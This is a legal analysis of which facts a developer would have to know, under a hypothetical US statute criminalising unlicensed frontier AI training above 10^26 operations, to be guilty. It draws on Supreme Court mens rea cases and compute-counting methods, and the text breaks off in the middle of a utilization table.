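# Which facts a developer must know to be guilty of training frontier AI without a license

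## The crime and the three facts a developer might not know

A licensing law for frontier AI would make it a crime to train a very large AI model without the government's permission. Frontier models are the most capable of their day, and lawmakers who single them out usually do so by the amount of computing used in training. Many federal criminal statutes in the United States punish only a person who acts "knowingly". In an AI licensing statute, that word would leave open which of three facts the developer must have known: that the training run was over the legal limit, that no license covered it, or that the law required a license at all.

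Whether a training run is a felony can depend on which facts prosecutors must prove the developer knew. If a company's engineers miscount, a run that everyone believes is legal can exceed the limit without a license. The case fails if prosecutors must prove that the people in charge knew the true count, but the same evidence could send someone to prison if prosecutors need only prove that those people knew they were training a model. An argument for the stricter rule is that a model that crosses the limit by accident may be as dangerous as one that crosses it on purpose, and a developer who can avoid conviction by claiming a miscount has less reason to count carefully. The argument against it is that years in prison are a harsh punishment for an honest mistake.

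No country appears to have such a crime in force as of December 2026. The European Union's AI Act contains a compute threshold, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) describes the thresholds in EU and US initiatives as triggers for reporting, capability evaluations and incident monitoring. Those requirements are much weaker than a license backed by prison. The United States has something closer, an executive framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. The Trump administration had not published it by mid-October. Only Congress can create a federal crime, so such a framework cannot by itself make unlicensed training an offense.

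The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. People who violate its pauses and prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison, according to the Office of Sen. Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the result as a permit system for work on advanced AI, while Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) places the final approval later, before public deployment. When the bill came out, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.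 Democrats have since won the majority, but Wilkins is not certain that the party's moderates will back the bill.

### The model offense

A sample text makes the question easier to handle:

> "Whoever knowingly conducts a training run of more than 10^26 operations without a license required by this Act shall be imprisoned for up to ten years."

This report calls this the model offense, using "model" to mean an example. Its wording is invented but resembles that of a Senate bill from December 2024, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which had the same figure of 10^26 operations, the same word "knowingly" and the same ten-year maximum. However, the bill punished deploying a model after a federal official had prohibited its deployment, so a developer could have trained the model without committing that crime.

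The model offense has four parts. The act is conducting a training run, the long computation in which chips adjust an AI model's internal numbers until the model performs well on its training data. The threshold fact is that the run used more computing operations than the law allows without a license. The license fact is that the developer had no valid license for the run. The licensing duty is the legal rule that such a run requires a license, which the definition of the offense includes through the words "required by this Act".

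"Knowingly" stands right before "conducts", so it plainly covers the act of training. That alone is a weak requirement, because training a frontier model costs millions of dollars and usually takes specialized hardware, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, and nobody does it without noticing. It is less clear whether the developer must also know that the run is over the threshold, that no license covers it, and that the law requires one. A court or legislature could answer yes or no to each separately, so this one sentence could define eight different crimes. Under the broadest, a developer would be guilty if it deliberately trained a model and the run turned out to be over the threshold and unlicensed. Under the narrowest, it would be guilty only if it knew the size of the run, knew that no license covered it, and knew that the law required one.

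The figure of 10^26 is a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations above which a legal rule applies to an AI model. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train the model, often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pistillo and colleagues liken it to the distance a car has traveled, whereas a chip's performance is more like the car's speed. Written out, 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros, and a data center performing 10^20 operations per second would reach it in about eleven and a half days.

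President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used that number. California's legislature put it into SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and then into SB 53, the transparency law that the state enacted in 2025. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, also uses it. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, that bill would license outside verifiers, not training runs, and would make it a crime to willfully violate a federal emergency order restricting a frontier model.

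Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for danger because it tracks capability fairly well and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Pistillo and colleagues want a threshold to work as a filter that prompts a closer look, and they warn that it does not precisely measure how harmful a model may be. A person who handles a live grenade has ample warning that it is dangerous, but nothing in a data center changes when a training run passes 10^26 operations. This matters for guilt because a developer who has the count wrong may have no other sign that anything is amiss.

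### An honest mistake about each

Suppose a laboratory plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, a little under the limit, and splits the work between two clusters of chips. A logging error leaves out some of the smaller cluster's operations. The true total is 1.1 × 10^26, but everyone at the laboratory believes the run stayed legal because they are mistaken about the threshold fact.

A company could know that its run is far over the limit but be mistaken about whether it has a license. For example, it might have held a license last year and applied to renew it. If the agency refuses but sends the notice to a former employee, the research team might start the run believing the license is still valid.

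A founder might correctly measure a run at 3 × 10^26 operations and know that the company has never held a license, but not know about the licensing duty. The founder may never have heard of the Act, or may believe that it applies only to companies that sell their models to the public.

All of these developers did what the statute forbids, but none meant to break the law. Whether they are guilty depends on what "knowingly" covers. The founder probably has the weakest claim to sympathy, since courts have long refused to excuse people for not knowing the law. A jury might well also doubt that nobody at the founder's company had come across the one statute aimed at its business, since a company that can pay for such a run can afford a lawyer.

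Only individuals can go to prison, so a prison sentence depends on what particular people knew, perhaps the executive who approved the training run or the engineer who started it. At a large laboratory, they may not have known the same things.

### Elements and states of mind

An element of a crime is a fact that the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt to convict. This is the highest standard of proof in American law. It does not require certainty, but a juror who has a reasonable doubt about any element must vote to acquit, even if the juror thinks the accused is probably guilty. The Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the Constitution requires this standard for every element.

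Some elements of a crime concern what happened in the world, and others concern the defendant's state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. A mental-state requirement specifies what the defendant must have known, intended or risked for the act to be a crime. The two kinds of element are easy to confuse in the model offense because a single fact can give rise to one of each. If the threshold fact is an element, prosecutors must always prove that the run exceeded 10^26 operations. The dispute is over whether they must also prove that the developer knew it did.

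The licensing duty is different because the judge tells jurors what the law is, so they hear no evidence on whether the Act exists. Prosecutors would have to present evidence about the duty only if the crime required the developer to have known of it.

Mental states come in degrees. Suppose a manager must decide whether to continue a training run for another week. If the counter reads 1.02 × 10^26 and the manager believes it, the manager who continues the run does so knowing that it is over the limit. Knowledge means awareness that a fact exists, and having reason to suspect it is not enough. Now suppose the counter reads 9 × 10^25, but the engineers warn that it may be missing a fifth of the work, which would put the run over the limit already. A manager who understands the warning and continues without checking is reckless, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified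 risk that a fact exists. A manager who never thinks about the count, when a careful one would have, is only negligent.

Because the model offense uses the word "knowingly", recklessness would not be enough for any fact that word applies to. A legislature that wanted the offense to cover the manager who ignored the warning could write "knowingly or recklessly" instead.

Under most federal criminal statutes, a person acts willfully if they know their conduct is unlawful. The manager who reads 1.02 × 10^26 and continues knows the threshold fact, but does not act willfully unless they also know that continuing is illegal. So a bill that punishes "willful" violations, as the FRONTIER Act would for its emergency orders, normally gives prosecutors more to prove than a bill that punishes "knowing" violations.

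Strict liability is at the bottom of the scale. It means the prosecution does not have to prove any mental state, and it can apply to a whole crime or to one element. The model offense could not be a strict-liability crime throughout, because "knowingly" must cover at least the act of training, but a court could still apply strict liability to the threshold fact or the license fact. The miscounting laboratory would then be guilty no matter how careful it had been.

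Strict liability is most accepted for public-welfare offenses. These are regulatory crimes, usually about dangerous goods, for which courts accept a reduced mental-state requirement or none. The standard example is shipping mislabeled drugs. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a company president's conviction for that crime without any proof that he knew the label was wrong. Prosecutors would presumably argue that frontier AI should be treated like dangerous drugs. Defense lawyers would presumably answer that ten years in prison is too severe for a public-welfare offense, since those have traditionally carried light penalties.

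### Mistakes and burdens

The laboratory with the faulty log and the team that thought its license had been renewed both made a mistake of fact, which is a false belief about what happened. The founder who had never heard of the Act made a mistake of law, which is a false belief about what the law forbids or requires.

In federal law, whether a mistake is a defense usually depends on the elements of the crime, not on the court's sympathy. If the prosecution must prove that the developer knew the run was over the limit, an element is missing when the developer sincerely believed otherwise. That belief is no defense if the prosecution need not prove knowledge, though a judge may consider it at sentencing. Ignorance of the law is generally no excuse because most crimes do not have knowledge of the law as an element, but Congress can write one that does.

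A mistake about the law can lead to a mistake about one of the facts that make up the offense. For example, a company might misread the rules on affiliates and so wrongly believe that its parent's license covers the run. Much of the argument in the leading cases is about mistakes of this kind.

The prosecution carries two burdens on each element of a crime. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence to make an issue part of the case, and the burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the jury on that issue to the required standard. An affirmative defense is a ground for acquittal that the defendant must raise and may also have to prove, often only to the standard of more likely than not. If the absence of a license is an element, prosecutors must prove that the developer had none. If Congress instead makes holding a license an affirmative defense, the developer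 must produce evidence of the license, so missing records would hurt the developer's case instead of the government's.

### The law that supplies the answers

The main decisions on how far "knowingly" extends are four Supreme Court cases interpreting federal statutes. *Liparota v. United States* (1985) was about the misuse of food stamps, and *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009) was about false identity documents. *Rehaif v. United States* (2019) dealt with people whom federal law bars from having guns, and *Ruan v. United States* (2022) dealt with doctors accused of prescribing drugs without authorization. None involved computing, and no court has ruled on a crime like the model offense, so any conclusion about a training run is an inference from these decisions.

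The inference, if correct, applies to federal crimes. A state court interpreting a state licensing law need not follow the Supreme Court's reading of federal statutes, and other countries may start from different rules. Germany's criminal code, for example, excuses a person who did not realize that an act was unlawful if the mistake was unavoidable. The founder who had never heard of the Act could argue for that excuse there, though the argument would be difficult for someone in a regulated business.

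## How courts decide how far the word "knowingly" reaches

Federal law has no general rule about which facts a defendant must have known. Berris and Foster explain in *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024) that the answer for any one crime depends on factors including context and earlier court decisions. Judges usually begin with the grammar of the sentence that defines the crime, then check whether the context supports a different reading. They also ask whether the disputed fact is what makes the conduct wrong, because they presume that Congress did not mean to punish people who were unaware of such a fact.

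### A verb and its object

The leading decision on grammar is the Supreme Court's *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009). In 2000, Ignacio Flores-Figueroa, a Mexican citizen, gave his employer a false name and a Social Security number that belonged to nobody. In 2006, he gave his employer new counterfeit cards in his real name, with numbers that belonged to other people. His employer reported him, and prosecutors charged him with two immigration offenses and aggravated identity theft.

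The identity theft statute adds two years in prison for anyone who, while committing certain other crimes, "knowingly . . . uses, without lawful authority, a means of identification of another person." Flores-Figueroa argued that prosecutors could not prove he knew the numbers belonged to other people. The government replied that it did not have to, because "knowingly" covered everything except the last three words, "of another person." The trial judge and the court of appeals accepted that reading, though three other federal appeals courts had rejected it.

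All nine justices sided with Flores-Figueroa. Justice Breyer, writing for six of them, reasoned that in ordinary English, when "knowingly" modifies a verb that takes an object, listeners usually assume that it describes the whole action, including the object. If a bank official says that Smith knowingly transferred money to his brother's account, listeners would assume that Smith knew whose account it was. Similarly, saying that someone knowingly ate a sandwich with cheese implies that the person knew about the cheese. The government countered that if John "knowingly discarded the homework of his sister", he might not have known whose homework it was. Breyer thought that the sentence, as people normally use it, implies that he did.

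Breyer added that when "knowingly" introduces a list of elements, courts ordinarily apply it to each one. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove Flores-Figueroa knew the numbers belonged to another person.

The model offense has the same structure, with the verb "conducts" and the object "a training run of more than 10^26 operations". Anyone told that a laboratory knowingly conducted a training run of that size would be surprised to learn that it believed the run was smaller.

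The government also made two practical arguments, and prosecutors in an AI case would probably repeat both. One was that if ignorance is no defense, people who use false papers will take great care to avoid a real person's number. Breyer answered that the question was whether Congress had chosen to get that extra protection by convicting people who did not know the number belonged to someone else, and he found the legislative history inconclusive.

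The other argument was that knowledge is hard to prove, because a person who uses false papers at work may not care whether the number on them is real or invented. Breyer replied that proof is easy in a classic identity theft, such as taking bank statements from someone's trash or using a stolen identity to get into a bank account. Where proof is harder, he wrote, the difficulty does not outweigh clear text, and a Congress that cared above all about enforcement would probably have written a different statute. Under the ruling, people who do not care whether a number is real escape this charge because they are at most reckless. A manager who ignores warnings about a faulty operation counter could try the same defense.

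### When context defeats grammar

Three justices agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning. Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, thought that the text settled the case and that Breyer should have stopped there. He objected to Breyer's statement that courts ordinarily apply "knowingly" to every element. He wrote that the statement might or might not be true of past cases, but was wrong as an instruction to judges, because a court should not expand a mental-state requirement that the text has carefully limited. On his approach, if a legislature puts the license requirement in a separate clause, "knowingly" probably does not apply to it.

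Justice Alito worried that lower courts would turn Breyer's point about English into a rigid rule. His counterexample was a statement that a mugger "knowingly assaulted two people", which went on to name one victim's employer and the other's hometown. Nobody would conclude that the mugger knew where the first victim worked or where the second lived. Alito accepted a presumption that a stated mental state applies to every element, but one that context can rebut.

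His main example was 18 U.S.C. § 2423(a), which makes it a crime to "knowingly" transport a person under 18 across state lines with intent that the person engage in prostitution or other illegal sexual activity. The grammar matches that of the identity theft statute, since the person's age is part of the verb's object. Yet the federal appeals courts had uniformly held that the defendant need not know the victim's age. They had also held that a defendant who knowingly helps a foreigner enter the country need not know about the felony conviction that makes the foreigner inadmissible.

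In both of Alito's examples, the defendant is already doing something wrong. Transporting someone for prostitution is still wrong if the person turns out to be 19. But a training run just under 10^26 operations is legal under the model offense, so a developer that misjudges the total may believe it is doing nothing wrong. The transport cases are therefore a weak guide for AI training cases, although prosecutors would surely cite them.

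Alito saw nothing in the context of the identity theft statute to rebut the presumption. He added that the government's reading made punishment depend on luck. Someone who invents a Social Security number would get two extra years if it happened to belong to a real person and none if it did not. Similarly, two laboratories could make the same logging error and be treated differently because only one ends up over the limit. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a developer can check its count or leave a margin below the limit.

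### Facts that separate innocent from wrongful conduct

The presumption about mental states is older than the grammatical argument, and it applies even where a statute has no word like "knowingly". In December 1948, a scrap-iron collector named Morissette went deer hunting on an Air Force practice bombing range in Michigan. He took three tons of spent bomb casings from the range, flattened them and sold them for $84. The casings had been rusting in heaps, and he said he thought the government had abandoned them. Prosecutors charged him under a statute that punishes anyone who steals or "knowingly converts" government property. Converting property roughly means treating someone else's belongings as one's own.

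The trial judge refused to let the jury consider what Morissette believed, reasoning that he had plainly meant to take the casings. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Justice Jackson wrote that knowing about the taking was not enough for guilt. Morissette also had to have "knowledge of the facts, though not necessarily the law," that made it a conversion, and he lacked that knowledge if he truly believed that nobody wanted the casings. Similarly, a developer who knows only that it is training a model does not know the fact that makes the training a crime.

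The Supreme Court went further in *United States v. X-Citement Video, Inc.* (1994), where it applied the presumption despite the statute's grammar. The statute punished anyone who knowingly shipped or distributed a visual depiction, if making it had involved a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The words about the minor were in a separate subsection, and the majority acknowledged that the most grammatical reading would limit "knowingly" to the shipping and distributing. It rejected that reading because a druggist who returned a customer's developed film without looking at it could go to prison for what the film showed, and so could a courier who delivered it.

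The Court held that the presumption applies to "each of the statutory elements which criminalize otherwise innocent conduct". The performer's age was such an element, because the First Amendment protects non-obscene sexual material made with adults. The Court also gave weight to the penalty of up to ten years in prison, the same maximum as in the model offense. Scalia, dissenting, accepted the presumption for statutes that are silent or ambiguous about mental state, but thought the majority had used it to contradict what Congress had written.

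In the model offense, the presumption covers both the threshold fact and the license fact. A smaller run would be legal without a license, and a run of any size would be legal with one, so a developer mistaken about either fact could believe it was acting lawfully. The presumption is harder to extend to the licensing duty, because Jackson required knowledge of the facts and "not necessarily the law".

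Prosecutors could also draw on *X-Citement Video*. In a footnote, the majority distinguished distributors from producers of the films. Producers can more easily find out a performer's age, so they can reasonably bear the risk of a mistake, and Congress had separately required them to keep age records. A developer looks more like a producer than a distributor, because it controls the chips and can count the operations. The majority also wanted to avoid a conflict with the First Amendment, and a limit on training runs may not raise that concern in the same way. These differences weaken the comparison, but they do not change the fact that a run under the limit is innocent.

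The presumption doesn't cover jurisdictional elements, which only establish that the federal government may prosecute. Congress often relies on its power over interstate commerce to create crimes, so a real AI licensing statute might cover only training runs "in or affecting interstate commerce". Prosecutors would have to prove the connection to commerce, but probably not that the developer knew about it, because a developer that mistakenly thought all of its chips came from its own state would be no less blameworthy.

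A court would probably reject a prosecutor's argument that the compute threshold is jurisdictional because it only marks where the licensing agency's authority begins. The Supreme Court described a jurisdictional fact as one that enhances an offense "otherwise committed with an evil intent", but under the model offense there is no crime of any kind below the threshold.

Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, a legal overview written for Congress, warns that the line between innocent and wrongful conduct can be difficult to draw in practice. He also notes that the presumption requires only the mental state needed to separate the two, which is typically at least knowledge of certain elements, but not necessarily all of them.

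### The Model Penal Code's answer

Many states have tried to settle the question with statutes based on the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private legal organization. Under section 2.02(4), if the definition of a crime states one mental state "without distinguishing among the material elements", that mental state applies to all of them "unless a contrary purpose plainly appears". A material element is, broadly, one connected with the harm that the law is meant to prevent. Jurisdictional elements are not material, so the stated mental state does not apply to them, as in the federal cases.

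For the model offense, this rule would require knowledge of both the threshold fact and the license fact. The licensing duty is different because section 2.02(9) does not require knowledge of the law unless the definition of the offense or the Code does. The founder who had never heard of the Act would probably lose, but would have an argument. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England 2023) quotes the drafters' commentary on false imprisonment, which applies to someone who "knowingly restrains another unlawfully". According to the commentary, the offender must know that the restraint is unlawful. The founder could argue that "without a license required by this Act" should be read the same way as "unlawfully".

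The Code is less clear about elements that the grammar sets apart, for example in a new clause. England shows that the commentary treats similarly structured sentences differently. For resisting arrest, the drafters thought recklessness was enough for the elements in the later clause, under the default in section 2.02(3) for elements with no stated mental state. For theft of lost property, they extended the knowledge requirement to the later clause.

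It can also be unclear whether a defendant must know the amount that makes an offense more serious. The seriousness of a theft under the Code depends on the value of what the thief took, and the commentary requires at least recklessness about that value. In *People v. Scheffer* (2009), however, a Colorado appeals court upheld a heavier drug penalty without proof that the defendant knew the weight was over one gram, because it treated weight as a sentencing matter and not an element. England disagrees with that reasoning but thinks the result was probably right under Colorado law, since the weight rule was a separate sentence in its own subsection. If a state similarly made all unlicensed training a minor offense and put the 10^26 figure in a separate penalty clause, a court might impose the heavier penalty without requiring any knowledge of the count.

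England counts nineteen states with a rule like section 2.02(4) and finds that they are just as likely to impose strict liability as states without one. The rule has thus restrained courts less than its drafters hoped. Congress has considered bills to create a similar default for federal crimes. Opponents argued that applying one to existing offenses could let corporate wrongdoers escape prosecution. According to Foster, no comprehensive bill had become law by July 2021. Federal judges sometimes consult the Code but do not have to follow it.

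### Four ways to write the offense

Small changes in drafting can change what prosecutors must prove. The table estimates how likely a federal court would be to require proof that the developer knew each fact. These estimates are inferred from cases about other crimes, which are too inconsistent to support precise odds. Hopwood (2022) blames careless drafting for inconsistent rulings on whether a stated mental state covers all of a crime's elements or only some. The law professor Darryl Brown argues that the deeper cause is that courts and Congress have not decided whether a guilty mind must extend to every element.

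| Wording | Threshold fact | License fact | Licensing duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Whoever knowingly conducts a training run of more than 10^26 operations without a license required by this Act shall be imprisoned for up to ten years." | Very likely | Likely | Unclear |
| "Whoever knowingly trains an AI model using more than 10^26 operations shall be imprisoned for up to ten years. This section applies only when no license under this Act covers the training." | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Unlikely |
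| "Whoever knowingly violates section 5 shall be imprisoned for up to ten years." (Section 5 forbids training runs of more than 10^26 operations without a license.) | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| "Whoever conducts a training run of more than 10^26 operations without a license required by this Act shall be imprisoned for up to ten years." | Likely | Unclear | Very unlikely |

The threshold fact is the easiest part of the model offense because the grammar and the presumption both favor the developer. The grammar does because the number is part of the verb's object, as "of another person" was in *Flores-Figueroa*, and the presumption does because the number separates a legal run from an illegal one. A court would need a strong reason from the context to convict the laboratory with the faulty log.

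It is slightly less certain that "knowingly" reaches the words "without a license", because they describe how the developer conducts the run and are not part of the verb's object. But the identity theft statute had a similar phrase, "without lawful authority", and the government reluctantly conceded that the defendant probably also had to know he lacked that authority. The research team that believed its license had been renewed would therefore have a good defense.

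Grammar alone would also favor the founder who had never heard of the Act, because "required by this Act" is in the same phrase. Breyer noted that *Liparota* extended "knowingly" to a lack of legal authorization, despite the old saying that ignorance of the law is no excuse. *Morissette* and the tradition behind that saying count against the founder. If a court found the text truly ambiguous, the founder could invoke the rule of lenity, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes as reading ambiguous criminal statutes against the government.

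Moving the license into its own sentence hardly affects the threshold fact, but the developer can no longer argue from grammar that "knowingly" reaches the license. Scalia would probably have stopped "knowingly" at the period. The developer would have to rely on *X-Citement Video*, where the Court applied the word to a separate subsection, and could add *Ruan*, where the Court applied it to an authorization clause that came before the word. The presumption also favors the developer, because licensed training is legal. The developer's odds of winning on this point are somewhat better than even, though a period is a stronger sign that "knowingly" stops than the punctuation in either case.

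A state court following the *Model Penal Code* might read the separate sentence to require recklessness. The research team would then be guilty if it had heard that the agency might refuse the renewal and went ahead without checking, provided the risk was serious enough. It would not be guilty if it had no idea anything was wrong.

Legislatures like the phrase "knowingly violates" because one penalty clause can cover dozens of duties set out elsewhere in a statute. In *International Minerals*, a 1971 case about shipping acid, the Supreme Court held that similar words require knowledge of the facts only. It rejected the literal reading, which seems to give the founder a complete defense for not knowing that the section exists. Under the Court's reading, a developer would have to know the facts that made its run a violation. The Court took the same approach in *Rehaif*, where a gun statute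 also used "knowingly violates". The phrase does not single out the size of the run or the missing license, so a court would have little textual reason to require knowledge of one but not the other.

Foster explains that when a statute does not mention a mental state, courts ordinarily presume that one is required, and the omission alone does not show that Congress wanted strict liability. In *Staples*, for example, the Court required proof that a gun owner knew the weapon could fire automatically, although the statute did not mention knowledge. The compute threshold is a similar technical feature, so a court would probably require knowledge of it too. *Staples* is much less helpful on whether a developer must know it has no license, because the Court did not require the owner to know that the gun was unregistered.

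Developers face the risk that a court will call unlicensed training a public-welfare offense. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* cites explosives and toxic substances as dangerous enough to put people on notice that regulation is likely. *Morissette* contains arguments for both sides. Jackson inferred a requirement of intent partly because theft is an ancient crime, and he said that a statute's silence about intent could mean something different in "an offense new to general law", which unlicensed AI training would be. He also observed that people accused of public-welfare offenses can usually prevent the violation with reasonable care, as a developer often could by checking its count and its license.

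But Jackson listed light penalties and little damage to a person's reputation among the reasons courts had accepted such offenses, which favors a defendant facing ten years in prison. The *Model Penal Code* sets a firmer rule for states that adopt it in full. If a statute doesn't specify a mental state, prosecutors must prove at least recklessness on each material element unless the legislature plainly intended strict liability. Even then, as England explains, a conviction without proof of fault is only a civil violation, which can't be punished with prison.

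## Knowing that the run exceeded the compute threshold

A developer's strongest defense under the model offense would be an honest belief that the run was under the compute threshold. The closest precedent is a case about a rifle that turned out to be a machine gun.

Harold Staples owned an AR-15, which normally fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. When police and federal agents searched his home, they found that someone had filed away a metal stop in the rifle and fitted parts from the M-16, its military version. When the agents tested it, it fired more than one shot per pull. That made it a machine gun under federal law, and possessing an unregistered one carries up to ten years in prison. Staples testified that the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it. The trial judge refused to tell the jurors that, to convict, they had to find that Staples knew the rifle could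 fire automatically. They convicted him, and he received five years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that prosecutors had to prove Staples knew of the features that made his rifle a machine gun. Justice Ginsburg, who agreed with the result, described three things the statute might require an owner to know: that he had the object, that it was a dangerous weapon, or that it had the features that brought it under the registration rule. The government argued that the second was enough, but the majority required the third. In an AI case, the equivalents would be knowing that training was under way, that the run was big enough to attract regulation, or that it exceeded 10^26 operations.

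In Staples v. United States, the government argued that all guns are dangerous and heavily regulated, so owners should find out at their own risk whether a special rule applies to theirs. Justice Thomas replied that people can innocently own things that are dangerous and regulated, such as cars. He doubted that Congress's failure to mention knowledge would be enough to show that it meant to imprison a driver who didn't know that his car's emissions had risen above the legal limit between inspections. The number of operations in a training run can likewise pass a legal limit without the developer knowing.

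Training below the threshold is also lawful, and it isn't confined to small projects. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Under the model offense, a company could therefore train one of the most capable models in the world without needing a license. A developer can't tell whether its run exceeded the threshold just from knowing that it is working at the frontier.

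Prosecutors would point out that Justice Thomas called the holding in *Staples v. United States* (1994) narrow and based it on what people can legitimately expect when dealing with a particular item. About half of American homes had a gun, and buying a rifle was a simple transaction in most states. Households don't own 20,000 AI chips. A company that rents or builds a large data center has lawyers and probably expects regulation, so prosecutors might compare it to the defendant in *United States v. Freed* (1971), who had unregistered hand grenades. The Court did not require proof that he knew they were unregistered, partly because hardly anyone would be surprised to learn that possessing grenades is not innocent.

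In *Staples*, Thomas identified a gap in that comparison. Freed knew that he had grenades, and the dispute was whether he had to know that they were unregistered. A laboratory that has miscounted its compute does not know that it has the regulated thing. Prosecutors in *Staples* could also argue that Congress had deliberately left out a knowledge requirement, whereas the model offense puts the word "knowingly" right before the act and its object. The Court required knowledge in *Staples* without that word, so a court would need an unusual reason to require less when the word is present.

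### Drug weights and stolen goods

Courts in some cases have not required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew a number. In *United States v. Collazo* (2021), an enlarged panel of the federal appeals court for the western states heard appeals from defendants convicted in a drug conspiracy. Federal law makes it a crime to "knowingly or intentionally" distribute a controlled substance, and a separate subsection sets the penalty by the drug's type and weight. Fifty grams of pure methamphetamine, for example, brings a minimum of ten years in prison and a maximum of life, while a smaller amount can carry no minimum.

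The majority held that the jury must find the type and weight of the drugs beyond a reasonable doubt, but need not find that the defendant knew either. It gave two main reasons. First, the word "knowingly" appears in the subsection that defines the crime, not in the one that sets the penalties. Second, the presumption that a defendant must know the incriminating facts protects people whose conduct would otherwise be innocent, and knowingly selling illegal drugs is not innocent conduct. The dissenters would have required knowledge because the weight can add so many years to the sentence.

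Theft works in much the same way. Under the statute that prosecutors used against Morissette, the scrap collector, stealing government property now carries up to ten years in prison if the property is worth more than $1,000 and up to one year otherwise. Courts generally do not require proof that the thief knew the property's value, so someone who steals a government laptop worth $1,200 can face the ten-year maximum even if they thought it was worth $800.

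Neither rule carries over well to the model offense. A dealer who is wrong about the weight or a thief who is wrong about the value has still committed a crime, and the number determines only how serious it is. But a developer whose run used 9.9 × 10^25 operations has committed no crime, because the threshold is 10^26. Prosecutors might cite the federal statute on moving stolen goods across state lines, under which there is similarly no offense unless the goods are worth at least $5,000. But that statute requires the person to know that the goods are stolen, and moving stolen goods is wrong whatever they are worth.

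Rules on carrying cash are a better match. Federal law requires a report from anyone who "knowingly" takes more than $10,000 in cash into or out of the country. Taking $9,000 without a report is legal, so the amount determines whether a traveler has to file one. It would be odd to say that a traveler who miscounted the money and believed it came to $9,000 was knowingly carrying more than $10,000. The comparison has limits because criminal penalties for failing to report require a willful violation, which is harder to prove than a knowing one.

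Even in drug cases, whether the defendant must know the quantity can depend on where the statute mentions it. A New York statute once prohibited "knowingly and unlawfully" possessing at least 625 milligrams of a hallucinogen. In *People v. Ryan* (1993), the state's highest court held that the defendant had to know the weight, because "knowingly" came before it in the same sentence. Possessing a smaller amount was already a crime, so the court went further for Ryan than a court would need to go for a developer, whose run would be legal below the threshold. Two years later the legislature changed the law so that prosecutors no longer had to prove knowledge of the weight. Congress could do the same for operation counts in one sentence. Thomas noted in *Staples* that Congress was free to remove the knowledge requirement for machine guns explicitly.

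*Collazo* would matter much more if Congress wrote a graduated offense. A law might require a license for every run above 10^25 operations and raise the maximum sentence at 10^26. A developer who knew it was training above 10^25 without a license would already be doing something illegal, and a court could well apply the higher maximum without asking whether the developer believed the run had passed 10^26.

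### Two ways to know

If prosecutors must prove the developer knew that the run exceeded the threshold, courts must decide what counts as knowing it. *McFadden v. United States* (2015) gives two answers. Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", stimulants whose makers had altered the chemistry of illegal drugs to get around the official lists. Federal law treats such a substance like a listed drug if it is similar enough to one and the seller intends people to consume it. McFadden said he had not known that the law covered his products. The trial judge told the jury, in effect, that this did not matter as long as he meant people to take them and their effects resembled those of an illegal drug.

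The Supreme Court disagreed and held that prosecutors had to prove he knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They could show that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he did not know what it was. Or they could show that he knew which substance it was, or knew the features that made it similar to a listed drug, even if he did not know its legal status. Thomas, again writing for the Court, relied on *Staples* for the second method.

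Both methods would work against a developer. An executive who has never seen an operation count might learn from a compliance team's memo that the next run is in the range that requires a license. The executive knows the run's legal classification but not the number behind it. An engineer at the same company might read 1.08 × 10^26 on a screen without knowing that Congress set the limit at 10^26. The engineer knows the fact that determines the classification, and a mistake about where the limit lies is a mistake of law.

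Chief Justice Roberts questioned the second method in a separate opinion. He suggested that knowing a drug's identity might not be enough if the defendant did not know the law controlled it, and he noted that the case did not require the Court to decide the point. An engineer who knew how much compute the run had used but not the legal threshold could cite his opinion, although the other eight justices joined the opinion he criticized.

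The case is harder when someone knows the figures needed to calculate the run's total compute but has never multiplied them. A manager might know how many chips the company used, their top speed, the share of that speed they achieved and how long they ran. Those four figures are in principle enough to work out the total, but the manager may still not know what it is. A jury could infer that an experienced manager had done the arithmetic, particularly if the result was far above the threshold.

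### How the operations are counted

That inference is much weaker when the result is close to the limit, because the arithmetic has soft spots. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe two methods of estimating training compute. One starts from the hardware:

> operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

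Peak speed is the largest number of operations per second that a chip could perform in theory. Utilization is the share of that speed the run achieves. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish, which lowers utilization. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models.

Take a run on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, which lasts 140 days, or about 12.1 million seconds. At full speed the chips would perform 2.39 × 10^26 operations. The real total depends on utilization:

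| Utilization | Operations in 140 days | Days needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 8.4 × 10^25 | about 167 |
| 40% | 9.6 × 10^25 | about 146 |
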